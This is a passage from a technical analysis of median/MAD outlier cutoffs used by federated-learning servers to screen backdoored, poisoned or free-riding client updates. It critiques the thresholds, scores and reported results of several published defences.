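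One way around the problem is to measure the false-flag rate instead of deriving it. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* sets its cutoff at the value that only a set fraction of scores exceeded in development runs where every client was honest, then keeps it fixed. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but the clients in the development runs have to resemble the real ones.

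### Why 50% is not a detection limit

The median and MAD have a 50% breakdown point, which means that contamination can move them without limit once it reaches half the observations. Contamination well below half can still move them far enough to matter, so *Insufficient Gibbs Sampling* overstates their robustness when it says that half the observations can be contaminated "without significantly impacting" them.

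By Rousseeuw's formula, if honest scores are normally distributed, attackers who supply a share ε of the scores can shift the median by up to Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)) standard deviations of the honest scores. That is 0.32 standard deviations at a share of 20%, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. Replacing the median with another estimator of the centre that shifts with the data would not reduce this worst case.

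Attackers can also widen the band. Suppose the clients at 1.3 and 1.4 in the running example are also attackers, and all four attackers score 2.0. The median is still 1.15, but the raw MAD rises to 0.30 and the upper limit to 2.04. The server accepts all four, although they are almost seven SDs above the mean of the six honest clients. With only two attackers at 2.0 and the original eight honest clients, the limit would be 1.74 and the server would flag both. Neither the median nor the MAD breaks down in either case.

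A single attacker can pass the rule by keeping its score low enough. In the running example, it could score 1.7, higher than any honest client, and still pass. This can happen without breakdown, while the estimates are nearly right, because the malicious model falls inside the band. For some scores, the median cannot break down in the literal sense. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two updates point in the same direction, always lies between −1 and 1, so attackers cannot push its median to infinity, but they can still move it across the whole range that matters.

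To limit such distortions, the system in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* also compares each update with updates it accepted in earlier rounds. This helps only if most of the earlier updates were benign.

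## Choosing how many deviations to allow

In the running example, the honest model furthest from the median is 1.2 scaled MADs away and the nearer attacker is 13.0 away, so any multiplier between those figures separates the attackers from the honest models. The choice matters when attackers keep their scores close to honest ones, and in rounds with no attackers, where every flag is a mistake.

### Raw and scaled multipliers

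A threshold of "two MADs" can mean two raw MADs or two scaled MADs, and the choice can change which clients the server flags. On their own, the eight honest clients in the running example have a median of 1.075 and a raw MAD of 0.15. A band of two raw MADs on each side of the median runs from 0.775 to 1.375, so the server flags the client at 1.4. A band of two scaled MADs runs from 0.63 to 1.52, so the server flags nobody.

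For normally distributed scores in a large round with no attackers, a two-sided rule with a threshold of k scaled MADs flags a fraction 2(1 − Φ(k)) of honest models. If the threshold is k raw MADs, the fraction is 2(1 − Φ(0.6745k)). A one-sided rule flags half as many.

| k | Raw MADs, in SDs | Raw, two-sided | Raw, one-sided | Scaled, two-sided | Scaled, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 | 17.7% | 8.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
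| 2.5 | 1.69 | 9.2% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.62% |
| 3 | 2.02 | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| 3.5 | 2.36 | 1.8% | 0.91% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

A cutoff of three raw MADs is nearly the same as a cutoff of two scaled MADs. Confusing the two units makes a bigger difference at higher multipliers (k). The raw rule flags about four times as many honest models as the scaled rule at k = 2, and about 39 times as many at k = 3.5.

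Published defences use thresholds covering most of the range in this table. If scores are normally distributed, Mahdavi and colleagues' TinyGuard, at its strictest setting of 2 raw MADs, would flag almost 400 times as many honest models as Shrestha and Joshi's threshold of 3.5 scaled MADs. Real scores can produce far more false flags than the table predicts. In rounds without attackers, Shrestha and Joshi's screen, which includes a second test, flagged 10.1% of honest models, compared with the 0.02% expected for normal scores.

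*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* applies the conversion from MADs to SDs backwards. It divides each distance by the raw MAD and then multiplies the result by 1.4826, when it should divide by that factor. With the formula as written, a cutoff of 2 lies only 1.35 raw MADs, or 0.91 SDs, from the median and would discard 36% of normally distributed data. The paper's software may do the calculation correctly, but anyone who copies the formula will get a far stricter filter than intended.

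### Where the usual cutoffs come from

The common multipliers all come from outside federated learning. Statisticians often call the MAD rule the Hampel identifier. Engineers clean up signals with a version called the Hampel filter, which replaces any outlier in a moving window with the window's median.

Many users learned of the choice between 2, 2.5 and 3 scaled MADs through psychology. In *Detecting outliers*, which has more than 3,000 citations, Leys, Ley and colleagues (2013) found that researchers still commonly looked for outliers more than three SDs from the mean, and urged them to use the MAD instead. According to *Multiple Desirable Methods in Outlier Detection of Univariate Data*, Leys and colleagues recommended a multiplier of 2.5, while Miller had earlier suggested 2, 2.5 or 3, depending on the purpose.

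Even this short history has become unclear. *Algorithm for Reliable Detection of Pulse Onsets*, a paper on heartbeats in recordings of blood flow to the brain, cites Leys and colleagues for a multiplier of 3. It uses 3 for suspiciously long beats and 3.5 for suspiciously short ones, and calls the choice "necessarily subjective".

The threshold of 3.5 comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, who expressed it in scaled MADs, so it equals 5.19 raw MADs. They chose it with the help of a simulation and intended it for labelling values that deserved a closer look. They wanted a formal and conservative rule for discarding data, but thought a much looser rule would do if someone was going to investigate the cause. A server that automatically drops every flagged model is discarding data, so by their standard it should set its threshold conservatively.

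A cutoff of 2 has a more recent source in work on backdoors. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, wanted to find out whether a single finished image classifier contained a backdoor. Their method works through every label that the model can give:

1. For each label, search for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the model give that label to almost any image.
2. Measure the size of each patch.
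3. Take the median and MAD of the sizes, and divide each label's distance from the median by the scaled MAD. The result is the label's anomaly index.
4. Treat a label as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its anomaly index is above 2.

A backdoor creates a shortcut to the infected label. If a small white square already makes the model classify any image as "Bill Gates", the search will find a patch about that small, whereas an uninfected label needs a much larger one. In tests on six infected models, the infected label's index was always above 3, while no label in the clean versions exceeded 2.

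This is good evidence for a cutoff of 2 in that task, but the 2019 experiments don't show that 2 is also the right cutoff for a federated server. In those experiments, the rule compares labels within one model, and Wang and colleagues assumed that most labels were clean because an attacker who planted many backdoors would risk discovery. A federated server compares models from different clients, trained on different data, and a fifth or more of them may come from attackers.

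### How likely a flagged model is to be an attacker's

Wang and colleagues wrote that a value with an anomaly index above 2 has a "> 95% probability of being an outlier", and that an index above 3 meant a probability above 99.7% that the model was infected. *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* makes the same 95% claim. This claim reverses a conditional probability. About 95% of normal values lie within two SDs of the centre, so an honest model has roughly a 5% chance of falling outside that band. The probability that a model outside the band is honest also depends on how many attackers there are.

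Let F be the false-flag rate and D the fraction of attackers' models that the rule flags. By Bayes' theorem, the share of flagged models that come from attackers is

εD / (εD + (1 − ε)F)

Suppose the rule catches every attacker, so D = 1, and flags 4.6% of honest models. If 100 of 1,000 models come from attackers, the rule flags those 100 and about 41 honest ones, so 71% of the flagged models are from attackers. If only 10 of the 1,000 come from attackers, it flags those 10 and about 45 honest ones, so 18% of the flagged models are from attackers. The table extends the calculation, keeping the generous assumption that D = 1.

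| Attacker share | Flags that are correct, k = 2 scaled | Flags that are correct, k = 3 scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 99% |
| 10% | 71% | 98% |
| 1% | 18% | 79% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 27% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 95% reading is most inaccurate in very large phone networks. If 0.1% of clients there are malicious, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical, 98 of every 100 clients flagged at k = 2 would be honest.

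*Neural Cleanse* applied the rule to a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, one of which was infected. The rule flagged that label and 23 clean ones. If each flag had been 95% likely to be right, about 23 of the 24 flagged labels would have been infected, rather than one.

If patch sizes were normally distributed, about 29 clean labels would fall more than 2 deviations below the median, close to the 23 that did. But no label in the clean version of the same model exceeded 2 deviations, so patch sizes cannot have been close to normal in both models. The rule may have worked so well on clean models because patch sizes, which cannot be negative, had a short lower tail.

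Wang and colleagues argued that the 23 mistakes were not a practical problem, because those labels really were easier to attack than the others and their repair method could treat all 24 without harming the model. A federated server that discards an honest client's update has no equivalent remedy.

### Trading false flags for misses

The attacker share also affects which multiplier is best. Suppose honest scores are normal with an SD of 1, attackers' scores have the same spread but a centre δ higher, and missing an attacker costs c times as much as flagging an honest client. A model with score x is worth flagging when the expected cost of accepting it exceeds that of rejecting it. Comparing the two normal curves at x, weighted by ε and 1 − ε, gives the best one-sided cutoff:

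k = δ/2 + ln((1 − ε)/(εc)) / δ

With δ = 4 and 10% attackers, the best cutoff is 2.55 if missing an attacker and flagging an honest client are equally harmful. With 1% attackers it rises to 3.15, because there are fewer attackers to catch and more honest clients to flag by mistake. If missing an attacker is ten times as harmful as a false flag, the best cutoff for 10% attackers falls to 1.97. The conventional range of 2 to 3 scaled MADs is therefore reasonable for a moderately distant group of attackers.

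The trade-off is steep near the top of that range. At δ = 4, raising the cutoff from 2 to 3 lowers the false-flag rate from 2.3% to 0.13%, but raises the miss rate from 2.3% to 16%. A cutoff of 3.5 raises the miss rate to 31%. If the attackers are only three SDs out, a cutoff of 3 misses half of them.

A server can't apply the formula directly because it knows neither ε nor δ. Attackers choose δ, and those who know the cutoff can aim below it. Their updates also widen the band. The cost ratio is a matter of judgement. Dropping one honest update from a large round usually does little harm, whereas accepting a backdoored one might do a great deal. That is a reason to use a low multiplier, unless the honest clients the rule flags are the only ones with a certain kind of data.

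### Rounds with many clients

A fixed multiplier also produces more false flags as the number of clients grows. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate this with a value three SDs above the mean of a normal distribution. A single draw has a 0.135% chance of being at least that high, but the chance that the largest draw is at least that high is 5.3% for 40 draws and 12.6% for 100.

With a two-sided band of two scaled MADs, the chance of at least one false flag in a clean round of n clients is about 1 − 0.9545ⁿ, which is 37% for 10 clients and 99% for 100. If flags are independent from round to round, an honest client that takes part in 100 rounds also has about a 99% chance of being flagged at least once.

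Davies and Gather took up this problem in *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993), which treats outliers as values that lie in an "outlier region" and develops a suggestion of Hampel's into a concrete rule. The standard correction makes the region depend on the number of values:

1. Choose α, the acceptable chance that a clean round produces any flag at all.
2. If the rule flags each of n honest models independently with probability p, a clean round produces no flags with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.
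3. Setting this equal to 1 − α gives p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n).
4. For normal scores and a two-sided band, the multiplier is then k = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2) scaled MADs.

With α = 5%, this gives a multiplier of 2.80 for 10 clients, 3.47 for 100 and 4.05 for 1,000. The multiplier grows slowly because the tails of a normal distribution thin out quickly.

The calculation treats the median and MAD as exact, which is a poor approximation in small rounds, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulation shows. They drew 10,000 normal samples of each size and recorded the cutoffs that produced various rates of false labels. They describe these rates as proportions of observations, but the numbers only make sense as proportions of samples with at least one false label. In a sample of 40, about 5% of individual values lie more than roughly two scaled MADs from the median, yet they list a cutoff of 3.60 for 5%.

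| Clients | Chance of a false flag at k = 2, exact MAD | k for a 5% chance, exact MAD | k for a 5% chance, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 2.80 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 61% | 3.02 | 3.78 |
| 40 | 84% | 3.22 | 3.60 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.47 | – |

As the number of clients grows, one column of multipliers rises and the other falls. With more clients, at least one honest model is more likely to land far from the median, which calls for a wider band. But the MAD also becomes more precise, which allows a narrower one, and between 10 and 40 clients this second effect is stronger. A server that applied only the textbook correction would therefore use its narrowest band in rounds with few clients, when the band should be widest.

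The simulation also explains the choice of 3.5. That cutoff wrongly flags at least one value in 5% to 10% of clean samples of size 10, 20 and 40. If the MAD were known exactly rather than estimated from the sample, the rate for samples of ten would be below 0.5%.

One of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's examples shows the effect of a noisy MAD. Their ten numbers include an obvious outlier, 2.34, and nine values between 0.76 and 1.11. The value 0.76 is 4.7 scaled MADs below the median, and they conclude that it is an outlier too, but it is only 2.15 SDs below the mean of the nine. It looks extreme because six of the ten numbers happen to lie within 0.05 of the median, which makes the MAD very small. In a federated round, a value like 0.76 could easily come from an honest client with slightly unusual data.

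Whether to correct for the number of clients depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag raises an alarm, bans a client or stops training, the server should control the chance of *any* false flag, which the correction does. If a flag only excludes one update from one average, losing two or three honest updates out of 100 hardly matters, but the correction widens the band and can let attackers through. With 100 clients, the corrected band would admit an attacker 3.4 SDs from the centre.

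### Setting the cutoff from honest runs

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* describes SURA, a system that sets its cutoff from honest development runs instead of using an existing multiplier. The server holds ten labelled images known to be clean. It blends each client's submitted model slightly with the round's average, then trains the result for 12 steps to do worse on those images. The score is the resulting rise in the model's error, and the server rejects models with unusually high scores.

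The researchers allowed 2% of honest scores to exceed the cutoff, which put it at 2.03 scaled MADs above the median. A normal distribution would have given 2.05, so calibration barely changed the cutoff here, but it confirmed that the normal figure suited these scores.

SURA was then tested in separate runs with 20 clients, four of them malicious. The clients trained a VGG16 network to classify CIFAR-100 images, and their data was very uneven. Across six backdoor attacks, SURA rejected an average of 95.2% of malicious models and 1.65% of honest ones. That is about 3.8 of the four malicious models and 0.26 of the 16 honest ones per round, so about 94% of the rejected models were malicious. The false-flag rate may have been below the 2% target because attackers with high scores widen the band.

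At these rates, the server would have accepted about 19 malicious updates over 100 rounds. The backdoors still worked on only 0.53% of images containing the trigger at the end of training, compared with 99.3% under plain averaging. Catching most attackers in every round was enough to suppress the backdoors, at least in this experiment. The cutoff also worked well when the researchers replaced the ten images without recalibrating. Across four sets of images, the system rejected 92.0% to 96.2% of malicious models and 1.4% to 2.1% of honest ones.

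The same configuration did less well on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, where the average success rate of the attacks rose to 26.13%. The rate rose although the clients' data was more even than before, which should have made attackers easier to spot. It was still lower than the rate under an earlier method, which was 79.55% with ten clean images and 48.65% with 500.

The cutoff may not be the cause, since the number and size of the training steps also stayed the same, and the paper gives no rejection rates for this test. If honest scores had heavier tails, the old cutoff would mostly have caused false flags, but if malicious models reacted less strongly to the 12 steps, recalibrating on honest runs would not have helped. Either way, a cutoff calibrated on one task is not ready for use on another.

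Another of the paper's experiments shows that changing the multiplier does little to improve a weak score. The researchers compared three ways of measuring the rise in error, each calibrated to the same false-flag rate. The weakest caught 42% of malicious models, and the backdoor attacks had a success rate of 81.7%. The next caught 84%, with a success rate of 29.0%. The full method caught 94%, and those ten additional percentage points cut the success rate to 0.83%.

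Calibration on honest runs also controls only the false-flag rate, so it doesn't limit attackers who design their models to score below the cutoff. Attackers who knew the defence but not the server's ten images succeeded less than 0.4% of the time. Attackers who also had those images and could adjust both the direction and the size of their updates succeeded 94.9% of the time against the same cutoff.

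### TinyGuard's sweep from 2.5 to 10

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the multiplier matters very little. They tested TinyGuard with cutoffs of 2.5, 5 and 10 raw MADs, using 50 clients that trained a model to read handwritten digits. A fifth of the clients were attackers that reversed the direction of their updates.

| k (raw MADs) | In SDs, if normal | Model accuracy | "Detection precision" |
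|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 67.8% | 0.800 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 69.8% | 0.798 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 68.9% | 0.800 |

The TinyGuard paper concludes that its method "does not require careful hyperparameter tuning". The reported precision varies surprisingly little across such a wide range of thresholds. Precision usually means the share of flags that are correct. If the rule caught all ten attackers and honest scores were normally distributed, a threshold of 2.5 raw MADs would also flag about 1.8 of the 40 honest clients, for a precision of 0.84. Thresholds of 5 and 10 would flag practically no honest clients, so precision would be close to 1.

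If precision has its ordinary meaning here, a value of 0.80 at all three cutoffs means that the rule flagged one honest client for every four attackers each time. If it caught all the attackers, two or three honest clients per round would have to lie more than ten raw MADs from the median, with hardly any between 2.5 and 10. A few clients with very strange data could produce that pattern, but getting 0.80 at every cutoff would be quite a coincidence.

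The figure of 0.80 may have a simpler explanation. The paper does not define "detection precision", and with 20% attackers, 80% of clients are honest, so two other quantities that might go by that name would equal 0.80 even if the screen flagged no clients.

| Possible meaning | Screen flags nobody | Screen flags a few at random | Screen works perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged clients who are attackers | undefined | 0.20 | 1.00 |
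| Share of accepted clients who are honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Share of all clients classified correctly | 0.80 | slightly below 0.80 | 1.00 |

The paper's other tests support the same conclusion. The figure was 0.801 with both 100 and 150 clients, and about 0.81 when the data was more uneven. Mahdavi and colleagues interpret the last result as a sign that attackers stand out more when honest clients differ more, which is the opposite of what most studies find. The figure stayed near the honest share across these tests, which would be easier to explain if the screen was removing few attackers.

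TinyGuard's accuracy in the sweep was also low, never reaching 70%. It reached 95.3% in the paper's main comparison, which used the same digits, attack, and numbers of clients and attackers. The gap could be due to a shorter training run or a screen that let most of the attackers through.

All of these runs used 20% attackers, so a test with a different share would help settle the matter. With 10% attackers, the figure would rise to about 0.90 if it merely tracked the honest share. If it was true precision and the rule kept flagging the same fraction of honest clients, it would fall to about 0.64. Until someone runs that test, the sweep is not good evidence that 2.5 and 10 raw MADs work equally well. The sweep also doesn't support the paper's recommended range of 2.5 to 3.5, since only one of the three cutoffs lies in that range and the paper reports no false-flag rate for any of them.

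## What is measured on each model before the rule is applied

The MAD rule needs one number per model, but each model has thousands to billions of parameters, so the server must first reduce each update to a single score. If honest and malicious models get similar scores, no choice of multiplier will separate them.

Statisticians have a version of the rule that handles several measurements at once. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, review a method that estimates a joint centre and spread for p measurements from the most tightly packed half or more of the observations. It needs more than 2p observations, and they recommend more than 5p. With ten clients in a round, the method could use at most four measurements per model, or one if the recommendation is followed. The small digit-reading network that Shrestha and Joshi trained has 105,866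 parameters, so treating each parameter as a measurement would require at least 211,733 clients.

Measuring only how far each update lies from the centre, across all parameters, discards a lot of information. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that outliers in high dimensions can't be identified one at a time, even when together they move the mean significantly. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, each of which varies independently among honest clients with an SD of 1. Honest updates then lie about 100 from the centre, give or take 0.7. An attacker whose update is ordinary except for a shift of 10 in one direction lies about 100.5 from the centre, which is within the normal range. If a fifth of the clients do this, the average moves by 2 in that direction. The attackers would be ten SDs out if the server measured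 only that direction, but it doesn't know which direction to measure.

### Four kinds of score

Most scores belong to one of four families. Here uᵢ is client i's update, w is the current global model, and ‖u‖ is the length of u (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The coordinate-wise median, m, consists of the median of each parameter across the clients.

| Score | Formula | Suspicious values |
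|---|---|---|
| Size | ‖uᵢ‖ | High, or very low |
| Distance from the centre | ‖uᵢ − m‖ or its square | High |
| Angle to a reference direction r | cosine = (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖) | Low, sometimes high |
| Behaviour on test inputs | accuracy of (w + uᵢ) − accuracy of w | Low |

A toy model with two parameters shows what the first three measures can detect. The coordinate-wise median is (3, 4), which is also the reference direction.

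| Submitted update | Size | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client with unusual data (5, 1) | 5.10 | 3.61 | 0.745 |
| Update scaled up tenfold (30, 40) | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| Update reversed (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |
| No training at all (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | undefined |
| Small hidden change (3.4, 3.7) | 5.02 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

Measuring the size of each update identifies scaled-up updates and clients that did no training, so a size score needs both an upper and a lower limit. It can't detect an update that has only been reversed (sign-flipping), because reversal leaves the update's length unchanged. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) lists sign-flipping among the attacks that size exposes, but this is true only if the attacker also enlarges the update. Backdoor attackers can also cap the size of their updates. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in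 Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* notes that updates shrink as training converges, which makes size less informative in later rounds.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* for using the Manhattan length, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. With d parameters, the gap between the longest and shortest vectors grows like √d in Manhattan length but stays roughly constant in Euclidean length. The larger gap does not help a MAD rule, because multiplying every score by √d also multiplies the MAD by √d, so the server flags the same models. The Manhattan length may still help against attacks that make many small changes, because the Euclidean length squares the entries, which gives small ones little weight.

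Distance from the centre detects both the scaled and the reversed update, and the rule flags only clients with high values. Mahdavi and colleagues apply it to short summaries of the updates, and Li and colleagues use deviations from a median only in the normalization layers. Al-Masri squares the distance, which stretches the upper tail. If the eight honest scores in the running example were distances, the client at 1.4 would be 1.46 scaled MADs above the honest median before squaring and 1.72 after, so a multiplier chosen for distances is stricter when applied to their squares.

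Attackers who make small changes escape this score. In one of Al-Masri's tests, three of ten clients nudged their updates slightly along the direction in which updates naturally vary. Accuracy was 0.685, against 0.681 for plain averaging. Al-Masri's method becomes plain averaging when no score is far above the median, so the similar accuracy suggests that the score did not separate these attackers from the other clients. The attack still did harm, since accuracy dropped to 0.566 with four attackers.

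The cosine exposes the reversed update and ignores size altogether, so it gives the scaled update a perfect 1. The defence in *Direction Alignment Inspection*, AlignIns, therefore caps the size of the updates that pass its direction tests. It measures the angle to the current global model and treats both unusually high and unusually low values as suspicious, because backdoored updates tend to have similar angles that differ from honest ones. A second score looks only at the K largest entries of each update:

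sign agreement = (number of those K entries whose sign matches the majority of clients) / K

This targets changes that the cosine over the whole model would drown in thousands of unimportant parameters.

*STAR-FL* (2026) sorts the updates into two clusters and treats the one with more similar members as malicious, because attackers share a goal while honest clients have different data. That reasoning would backfire if the honest clients all had nearly the same data.

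Behaviour on test inputs is the most direct evidence of harm, but the server needs suitable inputs. Training on wrong labels lowers a model's accuracy, but a backdoored model does well on images without the trigger, so its accuracy on them doesn't reveal the backdoor. To avoid this problem, *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* measures how a model responds to a few steps of harmful training instead of how well it performs.

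Some behavioural scores measure how much a model differs from the others, not whether it is harmful. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) compares how client models and the global model arrange inputs internally, and divides each client's distance from the median by the raw MAD. The client that stood out round after round was not an attacker, but the researchers had given it data from a different distribution.

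### Accuracy relative to the other clients

Shrestha and Joshi's method of October 2026 combines a behavioural score with a test of direction and size. The server takes each update's change in accuracy on the held-out images, gᵢ, and converts it to scaled MADs:

zᵢ = (gᵢ − median of g) / (1.4826 × raw MAD of g)

It accepts an update only if zᵢ is at least −3.5. There is no upper limit, because an update that raises accuracy a lot is welcome.

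A simpler rule would reject any update that lowers accuracy. The researchers avoided it because an honest client with unusual data can lower accuracy when the server tests its update alone and still contribute usefully to the average. Suppose eight honest clients change accuracy by −2.0, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and two attackers change it by −15 and −18. The simpler rule would reject four of the honest clients. The median of all ten changes is −0.6 and the scaled MAD is 1.41, so the MAD rule's limit is −5.5 and it rejects only the two attackers.

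The second test computes a quality score from the cosine c between the update and the coordinate-wise median, and from r, the update's size divided by the median size:

quality = (1 + c)/2 × e^(−max(0, r − 1.5))

The server requires a score of at least 0.55. An update of ordinary size passes if its cosine is at least 0.1, which allows angles of up to 84 degrees. An update with a cosine of 1 still fails if it is more than about 2.1 times the median size.

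The attackers in the experiments shifted every label by one, training the model to read a 3 as a 4, for example. On moderately uneven data, plain averaging reached 72.8% accuracy, compared with 98.4% for the full method. Using the accuracy score only to weight the updates, without rejecting any, also reached 98.4%. On very uneven data, this weighting reached 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for the full method. Evidently the accuracy score accounted for the improvement over plain averaging, and the hard cutoffs rejected honest updates as well as the attackers'.

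All of this evidence concerns wrong labels on handwritten digits, an attack that accuracy is well suited to reveal. The researchers did not test backdoors, whose accuracy changes could easily fall in the middle of the range for honest models, and they did not vary the −3.5 cutoff.

### Catching clients that do not train

Nakamura (2026), in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, turns to free-riders, clients that submit a fake update to receive the shared model without doing the work. A good fake looks ordinary, so Nakamura's detector, published in April 2026, measures how closely each submission resembles a known way of cheating:

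1. During training, each client counts how often each weight in the second-to-last layer changes by more than the layer's average. It submits these counts with its model.
2. A free-rider can fake an update by copying the latest change in the global model. The server knows that change too, so it computes the counts that such a fake would produce.
3. The client's similarity score is the cosine between its counts and the simulated ones, divided by the distance between them plus a tiny constant.
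4. The server marks a client whose similarity is more than five raw MADs *above* the median. For normal scores that would be about 3.4 SDs.

A second score measures how much a client's counts deviate from those of the other clients. Its cutoff does not use the MAD. With ten clients, the cutoff is the highest deviation minus 0.05, so this test always marks at least one client, even when all clients are honest.

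Nakamura tested each score alone against free-riders who imitated the global change with a little noise, and against others who added random noise to the model they received. One of ten clients was a free-rider. The income data come from Adult, a benchmark for predicting earnings.

| Free-rider's method | Data | Caught by similarity | Caught by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Income | 99.6% | 0% |
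| Imitation | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.6% |
| Random noise | Income | 0% | 100% |
| Random noise | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 100% |

The best multiplier for the similarity score depended on the number of free-riders. On the income data with one free-rider in ten, raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 raw MADs increased the share of flags that were correct from 78% to 97%, and no more free-riders were missed. With three in ten, the same change cut the share of free-riders caught from 99% to 69%, probably because their high scores increased the MAD.

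The complete detector clusters the clients before it uses these marks. It expresses both scores in raw MADs, sorts the clients into two clusters, and stops if the clusters are not well separated. Otherwise, it labels the more extreme cluster as free-riders if at least half its members exceed the cutoff on one of the scores. When one client in ten was a free-rider on CIFAR-10, the detector caught all the free-riders, and 96.4% of its flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of honest clients.

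With no free-riders, the false-flag rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.7%, or nearly one client per ten-client round. This may be due to the deviation cutoff. If the more extreme cluster contains only the client with the highest deviation, that client always exceeds the cutoff, so the check always confirms the cluster. Detectors like this need to be tested in rounds without free-riders as well as under attack.

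### Combining several scores

The blind spots in Nakamura's table are a good reason to use more than one score. Averaging the scores is risky because it can hide a strong signal. For example, an update that is six MADs from the median on one score and exactly at the median on two others averages only two MADs.

Huang and colleagues combine Euclidean length, Manhattan length and cosine into a single distance that allows for the correlations between them. They estimate those correlations from the ordinary covariance matrix of all the submissions. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) points out that this matrix is as open to masking as the SD. In its example of 59 Italian wines with 13 chemical measurements each, the ordinary distances reveal no outliers, while distances based on a robust covariance estimate reveal seven.

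Huang and colleagues reported that the attack they considered hardest had a backdoor success rate of 3.06% against the defence. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* reports tests in which six backdoors succeeded against the same defence 94.5% of the time on average, hardly less than under plain averaging. Masking may have contributed to the high success rate, but those tests don't isolate the cause.

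FedMAST, the system that *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* introduced in September 2026, uses voting instead. It computes 22 features of each update, including its size, its angle to other updates, and how the change is spread over the layers. It converts each feature to scaled MADs from the round's median and ignores the sign, so high and low values are equally suspicious. Three measures then summarize the features:

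- The round measure averages the two most extreme features in each of five families and takes the highest average.
- The pair measure takes the most extreme of four pairs of features, combining each pair as √(a² + b²). The pairs link features that an attacker would struggle to keep normal together, such as distance from past updates and the size of the change in a late layer.
- The history measure works like the round measure but compares the features with those of previously accepted updates.

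The server flags a client when at least two of the three measures exceed their own medians by more than three scaled MADs. It calculates the history threshold twice, the second time without the outliers found in the first.

### What a two-of-three vote does to false flags

Suppose each measure flags an honest client with probability p, independently of the others. Exactly two flag it with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the false-flag rate of the vote is

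3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 10% this is 2.8%. The formula also applies to attackers, so voting raises the detection rate only if each measure catches more than half of them on its own. Three independent measures that each catch 90% of attackers catch 97.2% by majority vote, but three that each catch 30% catch only 21.6%.

Independence is hard to achieve when all the measures describe the same update. If they always flag the same clients, the vote has the same false-flag rate as a single measure. The vote's rate can even be higher. At p = 10%, it flags 15% of honest clients if every client flagged by any measure is flagged by exactly two of the three.

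| Each measure flags | Vote, independent | Vote, always together | Vote, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135% | 0.0005% | 0.135% | 0.20% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% | 30% |

For normal scores and a one-sided cutoff of three scaled MADs, the top row gives a rate of one false flag in about 180,000 honest models, which is lower than any server should expect. More realistically, 10% of honest clients might have unusual data. Suppose each measure flags those clients 82% of the time and the rest 2% of the time, which again gives 10% overall. Even if the measures are independent within each of these two groups, the vote flags 9.3% of honest clients, more than three times the 2.8% from the formula, and almost all of those flagged have unusual data.

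FedMAST's three measures use the same 22 features, and its results against different attacks suggest that the measures are strongly correlated. The table shows the percentage of malicious updates above each measure's threshold before the vote. FedMAST also adds a separate spectral score, which tracks slow changes in the structure of a client's updates over many rounds.

| Attack | Round | Pair | History | Spectral |
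|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled model replacement | 86.5 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 64.5 |
| Trigger split among clients | 95.6 | 77.9 | 95.4 | 34.6 |
| Coordinated attack with decoys (3DFed) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Updates aligned with honest ones (LGA) | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 89.0 |

The three voting measures succeed or fail together. Against LGA, the vote alone could have caught at most 2.3% of malicious updates, since each catch requires two of the flags raised against that attack. The spectral score can reject a client without the vote, and it accounts for most of the 92% of LGA's updates that the full system rejected.

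Across six backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients in each round, FedMAST accepted at most 7.7% of malicious updates and kept the average backdoor success rate to 1.5%. It also rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates. The vote does not account for all of these rejections, because the spectral score's threshold is the 85th percentile of the clients' own scores, subject to a minimum, and can therefore flag about 15% of clients even when no one attacks. The errors also fell unevenly across clients. Five clients had 69% of their honest updates rejected, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall.

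### When attackers move the reference point

A score measured from the centre of the round has a further weakness. Attackers' updates shift that centre, and their scores then enter the median and MAD that set the band.

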